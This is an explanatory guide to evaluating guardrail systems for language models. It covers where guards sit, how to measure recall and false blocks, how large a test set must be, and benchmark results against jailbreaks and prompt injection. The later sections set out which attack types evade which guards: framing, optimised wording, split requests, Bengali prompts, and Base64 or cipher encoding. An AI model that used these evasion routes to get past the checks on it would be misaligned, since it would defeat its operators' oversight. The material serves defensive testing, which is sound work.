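# Evaluating AI guardrail systems before buying or deploying them

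## What is a guardrail system, and what can go wrong with one?

A guardrail system is software around a large language model that checks the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions, and blocks any that break the policy set by the application's operator. A bank may forbid its assistant from giving investment advice, a shop may cap refunds, and almost every operator wants the model to avoid fraud and keep customers' personal data private. Cloud providers sell guardrail systems with their models, security companies sell them separately, and AI companies and universities publish others that anyone can run.

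A guardrail system is made up of guards. Each guard is a detector or rule that receives a piece of text or a proposed action and returns allow or block. Many guards return a risk score instead, and the system blocks when the score passes a threshold. The system also determines what happens after a block. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of guards, describes the simplest case, in which a stock apology replaces the model's answer. Guards for agents often have more options. Those in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can send the model corrective feedback and let it try again before they block permanently and alert a person. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) adds the option of asking the user.

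### One request and its checkpoints

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's assistant is an agent, which is a language model connected to tools. When the model writes a request to look up an order or pay a refund, ordinary software carries it out. The agent fetches the order record and the returns policy, proposes a refund, and then tells the customer what it has done. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four points in this process where an operator can place a guard: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output.

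The input guard checks the customer's message before the model processes it. It can catch a forbidden request, but it can't check the model's answer or the retrieved documents. It also depends on an unaltered record of the conversation. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security firm Pen Test Partners had found weaknesses in the message checks of Eurostar's customer chatbot that could let an attacker alter earlier messages in a session.

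Another guard can check what the tools retrieve. The shop wrote its own returns policy, but a stranger may have written a product review, an e-mail or a web page. Some of these guards search the text for hidden instructions. Others, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls source-based, check whether the data comes from a trustworthy source.

The tool-call guard checks a proposed action, here a £40 refund on one order, before it takes effect. This is called action validation. The form of the call is little help in deciding whether to allow it. According to *LEANGUARD* (2026), a well-formed refund call may still be impermissible, depending on the state of the account, the earlier steps, what the customer has seen, and whether someone has already authorised or attempted the same operation. A guard without access to the order database cannot check any of this. Some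 operators have a person review the action at this point. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent whose order-cancelling tool pauses until someone approves.

The output guard has more information because it can compare the question with the answer. Wang and colleagues tested one open guard, WildGuard, on a collection of legitimate requests that look dangerous. It wrongly blocked more than 10% of them when placed before the model, but fewer than 5% when placed after it. However, an output guard must wait for the model to finish writing, and by then the refund may already have gone out.

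A guard may be part of a system's design and still miss much of the traffic. In OpenAI's agent software, input guards run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guards run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the shop's front-desk agent passes the kettle refund to a refunds agent, the operator has to attach the refund check to the refund tool itself. According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent's guard settings fully override those of its underlying model, so an operator who leaves tool calls out of the agent's settings gets no scanning of those calls.

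*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) counts 15 paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect. A gateway, a network checkpoint between the agent and its tools, checks only the calls that pass through it, and a program the agent starts may bypass it by opening its own connection. Monitoring inside the operating system covers nearly every path but receives none of the content, so it can record that a connection was made but not what was sent over it.

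### What guards are made of

The simplest guards are rules and patterns. A pattern for long digit strings will catch most card numbers in an answer with very little computation, and anyone can look up why it fired. But matching exact patterns is a weakness against people who are trying to get past the guard. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against filters for known bad phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. Rules work much better when they limit actions. A refund cap of £50 holds whatever the customer says, and David C recommends putting more effort into fixed limits like this than into keeping malicious text away from the model.

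Some guardrails are small classifiers trained on labelled examples of attacks and ordinary requests. Meta's Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the smaller model it protected in Wang and colleagues' tests. A classifier can recognise wordings that no list contains if they resemble its training data, but detection can drop sharply when they don't. Prompt Guard blocked all 1,000 jailbreak prompts in a sample of real-world attacks collected by researchers, but let through all 315 prompts in a Bengali set.

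A language model can also act as a judge. It receives the text, usually with a description of what the policy forbids, and writes a verdict. Llama Guard is a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned (given extra training) for this task, and GuardReasoner reasons step by step before deciding. Judges handle meaning and context better and can give reasons, but they generally need much more memory, and the ones that reason at length are slow. An operator can prompt a general-purpose model or fine-tune one for the task. *3. Output guardrails*, a design note for the British government's GOV.UK Chat, lists accuracy as an advantage of fine-tuning, and running cost, retraining and the need for a large training set as disadvantages.

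The judge also has to process the attacker's text. The US standards institute NIST (2025) warns that these detectors are open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. Wang and colleagues tested several judges on 203 injection samples. The attacks did not make the judges abandon their task, but the judges were only modestly able to filter them out.

Guards that judge wording are also poorly suited to judging consequences. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that erases a disk, where Llama Guard's verdict will depend on the surrounding text and not on the fact that the command can't be undone.

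All of these guards are separate from the training developers use to make models refuse harmful requests. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* distinguishes that training, which shapes how the model itself behaves, from a guard, which is an external filter that an operator can change without changing the model. The customer may not be able to tell which one blocked a request, since either can result in an apology instead of an answer.

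### Jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce something its policy forbids. For example, if the shop forbids its assistant from mocking competitors, a customer might ask it to write a comic play in which a shopkeeper mocks those competitors.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. In direct injection, the user types that text. For example, a customer might tell a shop's assistant to ignore the shop's instructions and answer in rhyme. In indirect injection, someone hides the text in content that the model will read. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden sentence telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

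Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap, since overriding the operator's instructions is one way to obtain forbidden output, and NIST classifies both as direct prompting attacks. Indirect injection needs separate treatment because the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. A guard that checks only the user's message will miss the attack, because that message is harmless. Injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. Databases once had a similar flaw, which programmers learned to fix by separating commands from data. David C argues that language models have no such separation, and that injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

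### Four outcomes and three rates

A guard can block an attack (a correct block) or let it through (a missed attack). It can also block a legitimate request (a false block) or let it through (a correct pass). Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products of its own, offers real counts. In tests that ended before 10 March 2025 it put 123 proven jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless ones through the filters of three cloud platforms, which it left unnamed, with every setting at its strictest. Platform 3's input filter produced these results:

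| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 123 jailbreak prompts | 114 correct blocks | 9 missed attacks |
| 1,000 harmless prompts | 131 false blocks | 869 correct passes |

Recall is the share of true attacks that the guard flags, here 114 of 123, or 93%. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags, here 131 of 1,000, or 13.1%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 114 of 245, or 47%. More than half of the prompts this guard stopped were harmless, and 95 of them were maths questions.

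Platform 2's filter had nearly the same recall, catching 112 of 123 attacks, and blocked six harmless prompts, for a precision of 95%. A buyer who looked only at recall would have picked the worse filter. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of traffic that is an attack. About one in nine prompts in this test was an attack, and the same filter's precision would be lower where attacks are rarer.

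### Who stopped the attack?

A missed attack does harm only if the model complies with it. Platform 1's input filter missed 51 of the jailbreak prompts, but only five of those led to harmful content. Evaluators therefore need two rates. The guard pass rate is the share of attacks that the guard lets through, whether or not the model complies. The attack success rate is the share that pass every guard and also get the harmful result from the model.

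Wang and colleagues measured both, with the same guards in front of two models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuses readily, while Vicuna-13b is far more compliant. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The results on two fixed sets of prompts were as follows.

| | Llama Guard on 1,000 collected jailbreaks | Prompt Guard on 315 Bengali prompts |
|---|---|---|
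| Guard pass rate | 56.3% | 100% |
| Attack success, Llama-3 alone | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Attack success, Llama-3 with guard | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| Attack success, Vicuna alone | 47.4% | 25.4% |
| Attack success, Vicuna with guard | 19.4% | 25.4% |

In the Bengali test, the guard stopped no attacks, but a vendor could still truthfully report that about 96% of attacks on the guarded Llama-3 failed. Llama Guard let through 56.3% of attacks in both pairings, yet attacks succeeded three times as often when it guarded Vicuna.

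*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) counts a guard's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. The researchers could do this because the guard always returned the same refusal sentence, which they identified by exact match. When the guard received encoded attacks as an attacker would send them, it made 28 blocks and the model refused another 34, so the guard accounted for 45% of the refusals. When the guard received the plain request behind each attack, it made 98 blocks and the model refused about one, so the guard's share was 99%. Testing a guard on decoded requests will therefore overstate its contribution, unless the product decodes its input.

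The guard's position can also distort the comparison. When the model refuses a request, an output guard has nothing harmful to flag, so its pass rate, as Wang and colleagues calculate it, partly reflects the model's own refusals. Averaged over nine kinds of attack on Llama-3, the attack success rate was similar with GuardReasoner as an input guard (13.5%) and as an output guard (14.1%), but GuardReasoner's pass rate was 28.0% as an input guard and 14.1% as an output guard.

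It makes sense to run the same attacks against the model alone, the guard alone and the two together. Attack success is the measure closest to the harm a customer or the public would suffer, but each result applies to one pairing of guard and model, so it goes out of date when the operator replaces either.

### What a buyer measures

A buyer has four things to measure. Robustness is how well the guard's recall holds up against people trying to evade it. Error balance is the number of missed attacks compared with the number of false blocks. Delay is the extra time users wait because of the guard. Coverage is the set of combinations of threat, channel, language and format for which the guard's recall has been measured. A guard with results only for English chat has no known coverage of Bengali or of tool calls.

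Improving a guardrail on one measure can make it worse on another. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also turns away more legitimate customers, and a judge model that reasons through each request can detect disguised attacks but makes every user wait longer. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, GuardReasoner as an input guard had the lowest average attack success rate but finished last in the overall ranking, which is based on an average that gives memory use the same weight as attack success. Prompt Guard finished first and added negligible delay, but it let through 60% of the attacks.

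## What should the test set contain, and how large must it be?

For some messages, nobody can say whether a guard was wrong to pass them until the shop using it has written down its own rule. For example, a customer might tell the shop's assistant that they missed the 30-day return period because their grandmother died, and ask for a refund anyway. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) lists a nearly identical message as an example of a social engineering attack, but a shop that lets its staff make exceptions after a bereavement would treat it as an ordinary request.

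### Labels and the policy behind them

Every case in a test set is labelled block or allow, and the guard's score depends on how often its verdicts match those labels. People often disagree about the labels. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 prompts from the public dataset WildGuardMix that were hard for automatic classifiers to label. Where more than one person labelled the same prompt, their agreement had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The new labels matched the dataset's own for 72% of the prompts, so a guard that judged these prompts exactly as the new labellers did would score only 72% against the dataset.

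*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why labellers disagree. Some misread the task, for instance by judging the user's question instead of the model's answer. Sometimes the policy is vague. A ban on "offensive language", for example, doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote some. And some labellers hold different views about what is harmful. Training helps with the first problem and clearer wording with the second, but someone with the authority to decide has to settle the third. A majority vote doesn't show which of these caused a disagreement. WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, another popular dataset, both provide safe-or-unsafe labels without detailed guidelines, so a buyer who uses them can't look up why a prompt was given its label.

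Combining datasets makes this worse, because each has its own categories. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged samples from nine datasets. Three language models from different companies relabelled every item under one set of categories, and the researchers kept a label only when all three agreed, which happened for 20,133 items. People decided the rest using strict definitions and standard examples. A buyer could do the same on a smaller scale, but three models can make the same mistake, so someone should also read a sample of the items they agree on.

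*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to tie labels to policy. It draws on more than 150 policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. A software agent collected the documents, and GPT-4o helped extract over 1,000 rules and group them into more than 400 risk categories. Models with weak safety training then wrote examples that each break a particular rule. For each example, a further prompt produced a counterpart on the same topic that complies with the rule. The set has over 100,000 items, and when a guard fails on one, the tester can see which rule it failed to enforce.

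Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards on it, and recall varied widely by domain. WildGuard caught 90% of violations of rules drawn from the EU's data protection law, 77% in finance and 50% in code generation. LlamaGuard 4 caught 76% of cybersecurity violations but under 4% of violations of rules from the EU AI Act. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the finance violations. Microsoft may never have intended it to enforce financial rules, but a bank would still want to know this result before buying the guard.

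GuardSet-X can't replace the buyer's own policy. Some of its labels may also be wrong, because they record what a model was asked to write, which may differ from what it wrote. The method is easy to copy, however. Suppose the shop's assistant must not reveal one customer's order to another. The tester writes one message asking where a neighbour's parcel is, labelled block, and another asking where the customer's own parcel is, labelled allow. A guard that reacts only to the topic will get one of them wrong.

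### Four kinds of test case

Public collections of known attacks are the cheapest part of a test set. A buyer can use them to compare results with other people's and to quickly identify a guard that fails on old attacks. They are little help in predicting how a guard will handle unpublished attacks, so the test set also needs new ones, preferably written by several people who know the service and what an attacker might want from it.

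The other two parts consist of legitimate requests. Ordinary traffic is a random sample of messages from the buyer's own service, and only this part can show what share of real customers the guard would turn away. Hard benign prompts are harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. Guards block these more often than ordinary messages, so testers should report the two rates separately.

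The test set must include legitimate requests as well as attacks. Red Hat, a software company, points out in a September 2026 tutorial that a guard which blocks every message scores 100% on a test made only of attacks. Even on a mixed test, accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can mislead. In the tutorial's roughly even mix of attacks and harmless prompts, a guard made of text patterns passed 97% of the harmless prompts but caught only 17% of the attacks, and its accuracy was 51%. With nine harmless prompts to each attack, the same guard would have an accuracy of about 89% and would still miss five attacks in six. Unlike accuracy, recall and the false-block rate do not depend on the proportion of attacks in the test.

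### Contamination, and a test of ten guards

Public datasets are an obvious source of training examples for guard developers. If a guard was trained on prompts that are in the test, its score partly measures memory, a problem called contamination. One collection of classified jailbreak prompts, which any guard developer can download, is in both Red Hat's ready-made benchmark and the public part of Young's test.

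Young ran ten openly available guards on 1,445 English prompts, once each. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets (800 attacks and harmful requests, and 500 harmless conversations). The other 145 were new, and 135 of them were labeled "refuse". Most of the new prompts set a request in a respectable context, such as academic research (47 prompts) or company business (28).

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts but 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that benchmark scores may mislead, and that guards should be judged mainly on how well they handle new prompts.

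These figures are accuracies, though, and the two sets have very different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. A permissive guard scores well on the 500 harmless conversations in the public set, but the new set has only ten harmless prompts. Readers can also calculate recall from the paper's totals, within a narrow range that depends on how each guard did on those ten.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
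|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

(The accuracies come from the paper's main tables. Its error analysis gives some figures that don't match them.)

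The three strongest guards caught a much smaller share of the new attacks than of the public ones, while LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets. Its accuracy still fell by 26 points, almost entirely because the new set lacks harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also held steady, but it missed half the attacks in each set and wrongly blocked about a third of the harmless prompts, which few buyers would accept. It did somewhat better than Qwen3Guard on the new attacks, but a small gap between public and new scores is not a reason to choose a guard when both scores are poor.

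The new set is small, but its margin of error of about 8 points cannot explain a fall of more than 50 points in Qwen3Guard's recall. A more serious problem is that Young wrote the new prompts and may have favoured kinds of attack that seemed likely to succeed. Some of the prompts are also hard to call attacks. One asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and another asks how ransomware works, for a cybersecurity thesis. Plenty of operators would want their assistant to answer both. The labellers agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), so they applied the same standard, but a given buyer might not share it. Even on the generous assumption that 45 of the 135 prompts labelled "refuse" were legitimate and Qwen3Guard allowed them all, its recall on the remaining 90 would be no higher than 54%.

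So the drop is probably real, but Young acknowledges that contamination may not be the cause. The new prompts also differ in style, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) offers good evidence that style alone can produce a large gap. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, used 18 datasets to train and test attack detectors in two ways. In the first, the detector trained on some prompts from every dataset and was tested on other prompts from the same datasets. In the second, it trained on all the datasets except one and was tested on the one left out. The detector had not seen the test prompts in either case, so memory of particular prompts can't explain the difference in results.

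Fomin still found a large difference in AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For detectors built on one Llama model, AUC was 0.996 on familiar datasets and 0.912 on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but barely changed on another. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only office e-mails, a detector can do very well by learning to tell the datasets apart. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, an earlier comparison of 18 defences, also found that results varied considerably with the style of jailbreak, and that simple baselines could compete with many of the most advanced defences on unfamiliar data.

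The two causes call for different precautions. To reduce the risk of contamination, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends keeping test questions or answers private. The guidance covers tests of what models can do and excludes safeguard testing, but the same reasoning applies. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a national NIST program, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see. A buyer who sends private prompts to a vendor's hosted guard reveals them to the vendor, so the buyer should either write new prompts for the next round or get the vendor to promise not to keep the old ones.

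If one person writes all the new attacks, the test measures how well the guard handles that person's style, even if the attacks are kept secret. Using several writers and sources helps more than secrecy does. Reporting recall separately for each source is also useful, because an average can hide a source on which the guard catches almost nothing.

### When a guard answers the question

Young also found that two guards sometimes replied to a message as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. The Granite guard responded to a request for a fake news article for a journalism class by starting one about coffee making people immortal. When a supposed VIP customer claimed to have unlimited returns, Nemotron replied as if this were true and requested the order number.

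The percentages come from an automatic search for long, conversational replies, and Young checked only a sample of those replies by hand. The percentages also don't measure how often the replies were harmful. One of the paper's examples is a bland account of how banks verify payments, answering a question that many people would consider harmless.

Young argues that this turns a defence into a source of harmful content. That would happen only if the user saw the guard's reply, which normally goes only to the software that reads the verdict. A more likely danger is that this software checks for the word "unsafe" and allows everything else, so a chatty reply from the guard lets the content through. Testers should therefore count replies that contain no verdict as a separate result, and check what the guardrail system does with them.

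A guard's accuracy can depend as much on the wording of its own instructions as on the attack. When Young tried seven instruction templates on five of the guards, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one point, but Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A result therefore applies to a guard with particular instructions, so the buyer should test each guard with the instructions it will use in deployment.

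### How many cases?

A test score measures how a guard performs on the prompts in the test, but the buyer wants to know how it would perform on similar prompts outside the test. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. It notes that generalized accuracy is more uncertain because its estimate must account for the chance selection of test prompts.

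The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula. If a guard gets a share p right on n independent cases, the interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Platform 3's recall in Unit 42's test was 114 of 123, and the formula gives a range of 88.1% to 97.3%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Position* that such intervals are usually too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases. The Wilson interval, a common alternative for small samples, runs from 86.7% to 96.1%.

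The simple formula fails when a guard makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. By the rule of three, the true error rate after n cases without an error could still be as high as about 3/n. If a guard wrongly blocks one legitimate message in 1,000, the chance that it passes 3,000 in a row is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1%, at the usual 95% standard, therefore takes about 3,000 legitimate messages with no false blocks, or about 4,700 with one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial.

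| Independent cases | Highest plausible error rate after a clean run | Margin around a recall of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | ±5.9 points |
| 300 | 1% | ±3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | ±1.9 points |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | ±1.1 points |

These numbers apply separately to each figure the buyer wants to report. If 1,000 attacks cover ten types of threat equally, the recall for each type is measured on 100 cases and has a margin of error of about 6 points.

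To find the false blocks in a sample of 3,000 messages, the tester runs the sample through the guard and reads only the messages it flags. If it flags 1%, the tester reads 30 messages. This method won't find attacks that the guard missed, which is one reason to measure recall on a separate set. Even a precise recall figure describes only attacks like those in the test, because attackers look for whatever the guard misses. The interval around false blocks doesn't need this caveat, since ordinary customers keep sending roughly the same messages as before.

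### Comparing two guards

When a buyer tests two guards on the same prompts, both guards will be right or both will be wrong on most of them, and those prompts don't show which guard is better. McNemar's test uses only the prompts that one guard gets right and the other gets wrong. Let b be the number that only the first guard gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If (b − c)²/(b + c) is greater than 3.84, two equally good guards would differ this much by chance less than 5% of the time.

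Suppose guard A catches 900 of 1,000 attacks and guard B catches 880. If A caught 45 that B missed and B caught 25 that A missed, McNemar's test gives 400/70, or 5.7, and A is probably better. If those counts were 120 and 100, the test gives 400/220, or 1.8, and the difference could easily be luck. A buyer can't tell these cases apart from the totals alone, so it's worth asking vendors for results prompt by prompt.

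In Unit 42's comparison, Platform 3 caught only two more jailbreak prompts than Platform 2. The result therefore can't exceed 2, however many prompts the two platforms disagreed on, and the test gives no reason to prefer Platform 3 for its recall. On the harmless prompts, Platform 3 wrongly blocked 131 and Platform 2 blocked six, so the result is at least 114, which is a clear difference.

A buyer can also calculate in advance how large the test must be. In Miller's example, a test needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 percentage points. For guards that give yes-or-no verdicts, the variation assumed in the example corresponds to two guards disagreeing on about one prompt in nine. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a 1-point difference would take nine times as many, or about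 8,700.

Comparing many guards increases the chance that one will wrongly appear better than another. Young's ten guards form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level by chance. Young therefore used a stricter threshold of 0.11% for each pair. The Python library *evalci* (2026) makes such corrections and calculates sample sizes.

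### Variants and repeated runs

All of these calculations assume independent cases. Attack sets often break that assumption, because it's easy to make 500 attacks by inserting 50 different requests into each of ten templates. A guard will probably block most of a template's 50 variants if it recognises the template and miss most of them otherwise, so the 500 attacks give little more information than ten would.

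A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent cases a set of template variants is worth. It divides the number of variants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results for variants of the same template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at 0.74 for school maths problems generated from templates. At that value, 500 variants of ten templates are worth 500/37.3, or about 13 independent cases, and the margin of error around a recall of 90% grows from under 3 percentage points to roughly 16. Attack templates may behave differently from maths templates, but even with a correlation of 0.2, the 500 variants would be worth only about 46 cases.

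Qiu also measured how much scores varied from one draw of problems to the next. The standard deviation was 2.7 points for 100 problems drawn from 100 templates, and 9.2 points for ten variants of each of ten templates. Statistical corrections help only partly, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates in general vary. It is better to write more templates and fewer variants of each. Legitimate traffic has the same problem in a milder form, since messages from one conversation resemble each other, so the 3,000 clean passes should come from as many different customers as possible.

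Language models used as judges may give different verdicts on the same prompt, which adds another source of variation. Running each prompt several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, and only adding questions will reduce it. A tester who counts five runs of 200 prompts as 1,000 cases instead of 200 will report a confidence interval that is too narrow.

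A test should run the judge at the temperature that the guard will have in service. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Miller advises against lowering it to remove the variation, because that changes the model's behaviour and can shift the score. The variation also matters because users can retry. If a guard blocks a particular attack nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, a customer who sends the same message ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once.

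## How is a guard tested against single-prompt jailbreaks and disguised text?

In a single-prompt jailbreak, the whole attack is in one message. The attacker takes a request that the guard or the model would normally reject and changes its form but not its meaning. A guard that detects one kind of change can miss another almost entirely, so a test needs to include every kind of attack and give a separate result for each.

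### What the attacker changes

Some attacks change only the framing of a harmful request. Role play makes the request part of a story, and a professional pretext presents it as research or staff training. People used to write these attacks by hand, but programs now write them too. LLM-Fuzzer varies human-written templates, while TAP has a language model repeatedly rewrite the request in response to the target's answers. Novelists and researchers frame harmless requests in the same ways, so the hard benign prompts should include such requests.

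Other attacks use a program to optimise the prompt's wording. Over hundreds of rounds, the program makes small changes and keeps those that make the model more likely to comply. GCG adds near-gibberish after the request, while AutoDAN produces readable text.

An attacker can also split a request into parts that look harmless separately and have the model reassemble them, as DrAttack does. The attacker can instead translate the request, especially into a language the guard's developers hardly covered.

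Disguised text keeps the words but changes the characters that represent them. Base64 represents any data with 64 letters, digits and symbols, and programmers routinely use it to send files through text-only systems. Ciphers replace or rearrange letters. Look-alike characters from other alphabets can stand in for ordinary letters, and invisible characters can break up a word without changing what a person sees. According to *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, such disguises evade filters by making a request unlike the text in the model's safety training. A guard has the same weakness if its training examples were all in plain text.

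### The same guards against seven attacks

Wang and colleagues tested nine guards, some of them in two versions, against nine types of attack. Two are conversations, which the next section covers. Two of the seven single-prompt attacks are fixed collections, the 1,000 real-world jailbreaks and 315 Bengali prompts mentioned earlier. The other five start from the same 100 harmful instructions. GCG and AutoDAN each ran for 500 rounds against the target model, and GPT-4o prepared the split requests for DrAttack. None of the attacks used Base64 or a cipher.

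This table shows the guard pass rates of five input guards in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Attack | What it changes | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected jailbreaks | Framing | 100% | 56% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | Framing | 100% | 68% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| TAP | Framing | 100% | 46% | 94% | 6% | 7% |
| GCG | Optimised wording | 62% | 39% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
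| AutoDAN | Optimised wording | 100% | 48% | 42% | 2% | 1% |
| DrAttack | Splitting | 100% | 84% | 94% | 50% | 36% |
| Bengali prompts | Language | 100% | 95% | 100% | 80% | 35% |

The perplexity filter blocks text that is too improbable according to a language model. It caught 38 of the 100 GCG prompts, which contain gibberish, and none of the other attacks. WildGuard and GuardReasoner stopped at least 93% of the attacks that changed framing or used optimised wording, but they were much weaker against split requests and Bengali prompts.

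Prompt Guard has the most uneven results. It stopped every collected jailbreak and every LLM-Fuzzer prompt but only six of the 100 TAP prompts, although all three attacks work by framing. This is possibly because LLM-Fuzzer reuses templates like those people share online, while TAP writes new text. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ran five of the seven attacks against Prompt Guard with the same target model and got the same pass rates. They suspect that the guard is overfitted to particular datasets, meaning it has learned the quirks of those examples rather than what attacks have in common.

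Prompt Guard's pass rate averaged 0.597 across all nine attacks, but the attack success rate averaged 0.163. Llama-3's own refusals account for the difference, so the next table compares attack success with and without the guard.

| Attack | Prompt Guard's pass rate | Attack success, Llama-3 alone | Attack success, with Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected jailbreaks | 0% | 7.8% | 0% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 0% | 49% | 0% |
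| TAP | 94% | 13% | 17% |
| GCG | 8% | 13% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 42% | 2% | 2% |
| DrAttack | 94% | 10% | 10% |
| Bengali prompts | 100% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The guard eliminated successful attacks of three types and made no measurable difference to the other four. With 100 prompts, the rise from 13% to 17% for TAP could easily be chance. A buyer who saw only the average of 0.163 might conclude that the guard gives moderate protection against everything. The average also depends heavily on which attacks the researchers included. For the seven single-prompt attacks alone, the pass rate was 48% and the success rate was under 5%.

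Wang and colleagues' target models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) and Vicuna-13b-v1.5 (2023), were small and are now old. The pass rates on the two fixed collections still apply to the guard versions tested, but the attack success rates don't reliably predict results on current models. A newer model may refuse more often, but it may also be better at reassembling a split request or reading an encoded one.

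### Guards and encoded prompts

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that includes encoding. It tested 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. The attacks came from a public dataset of harmful prompts that covers ten attack strategies, and the harmless prompts came from real chatbot conversations. Four language models responded to the prompts. Two had their usual safety training, and the other two were copies edited to stop them refusing.

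All four models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can contain harmful instructions even when the answer is a refusal, which matters if an operator displays or stores it. Each guard therefore classified the prompt, the reasoning and the answer separately. The average F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), was 75.8% for prompts, 70.5% for answers and 66.3% for reasoning. Of the 18 guards, 14 scored highest on prompts and lowest on reasoning.

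Some of the prompts were in Base64 or a cipher, and most guards scored far lower on these.

| Guard | Prompts: all | Prompts: encoded | Reasoning: all | Reasoning: encoded | Answers: all | Answers: encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 4.6% | 82.6% | 15.3% | 84.2% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4% | 43.5% | 75.7% | 3.7% | 83.6% | 5.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 48.4% | 84.3% | 38.9% | 86.1% | 35.2% |
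| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 0% | 59.6% | 22.7% | 69.9% | 2.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 73.1% | 55.0% | 63.1% | 1.9% | 66.0% | 2.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 60.5% | 47.3% | 59.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 40.1% |

PolyGuard-8B had the best score on prompts overall and one of the worst on encoded prompts. But the encoded scores are hard to interpret. ShieldGemma's 2B and 9B versions had the same encoded scores in all three columns. The most likely explanation is that both versions flagged everything. If so, 12 of the other 16 guards scored worse on encoded prompts than a guard that blocks every message.

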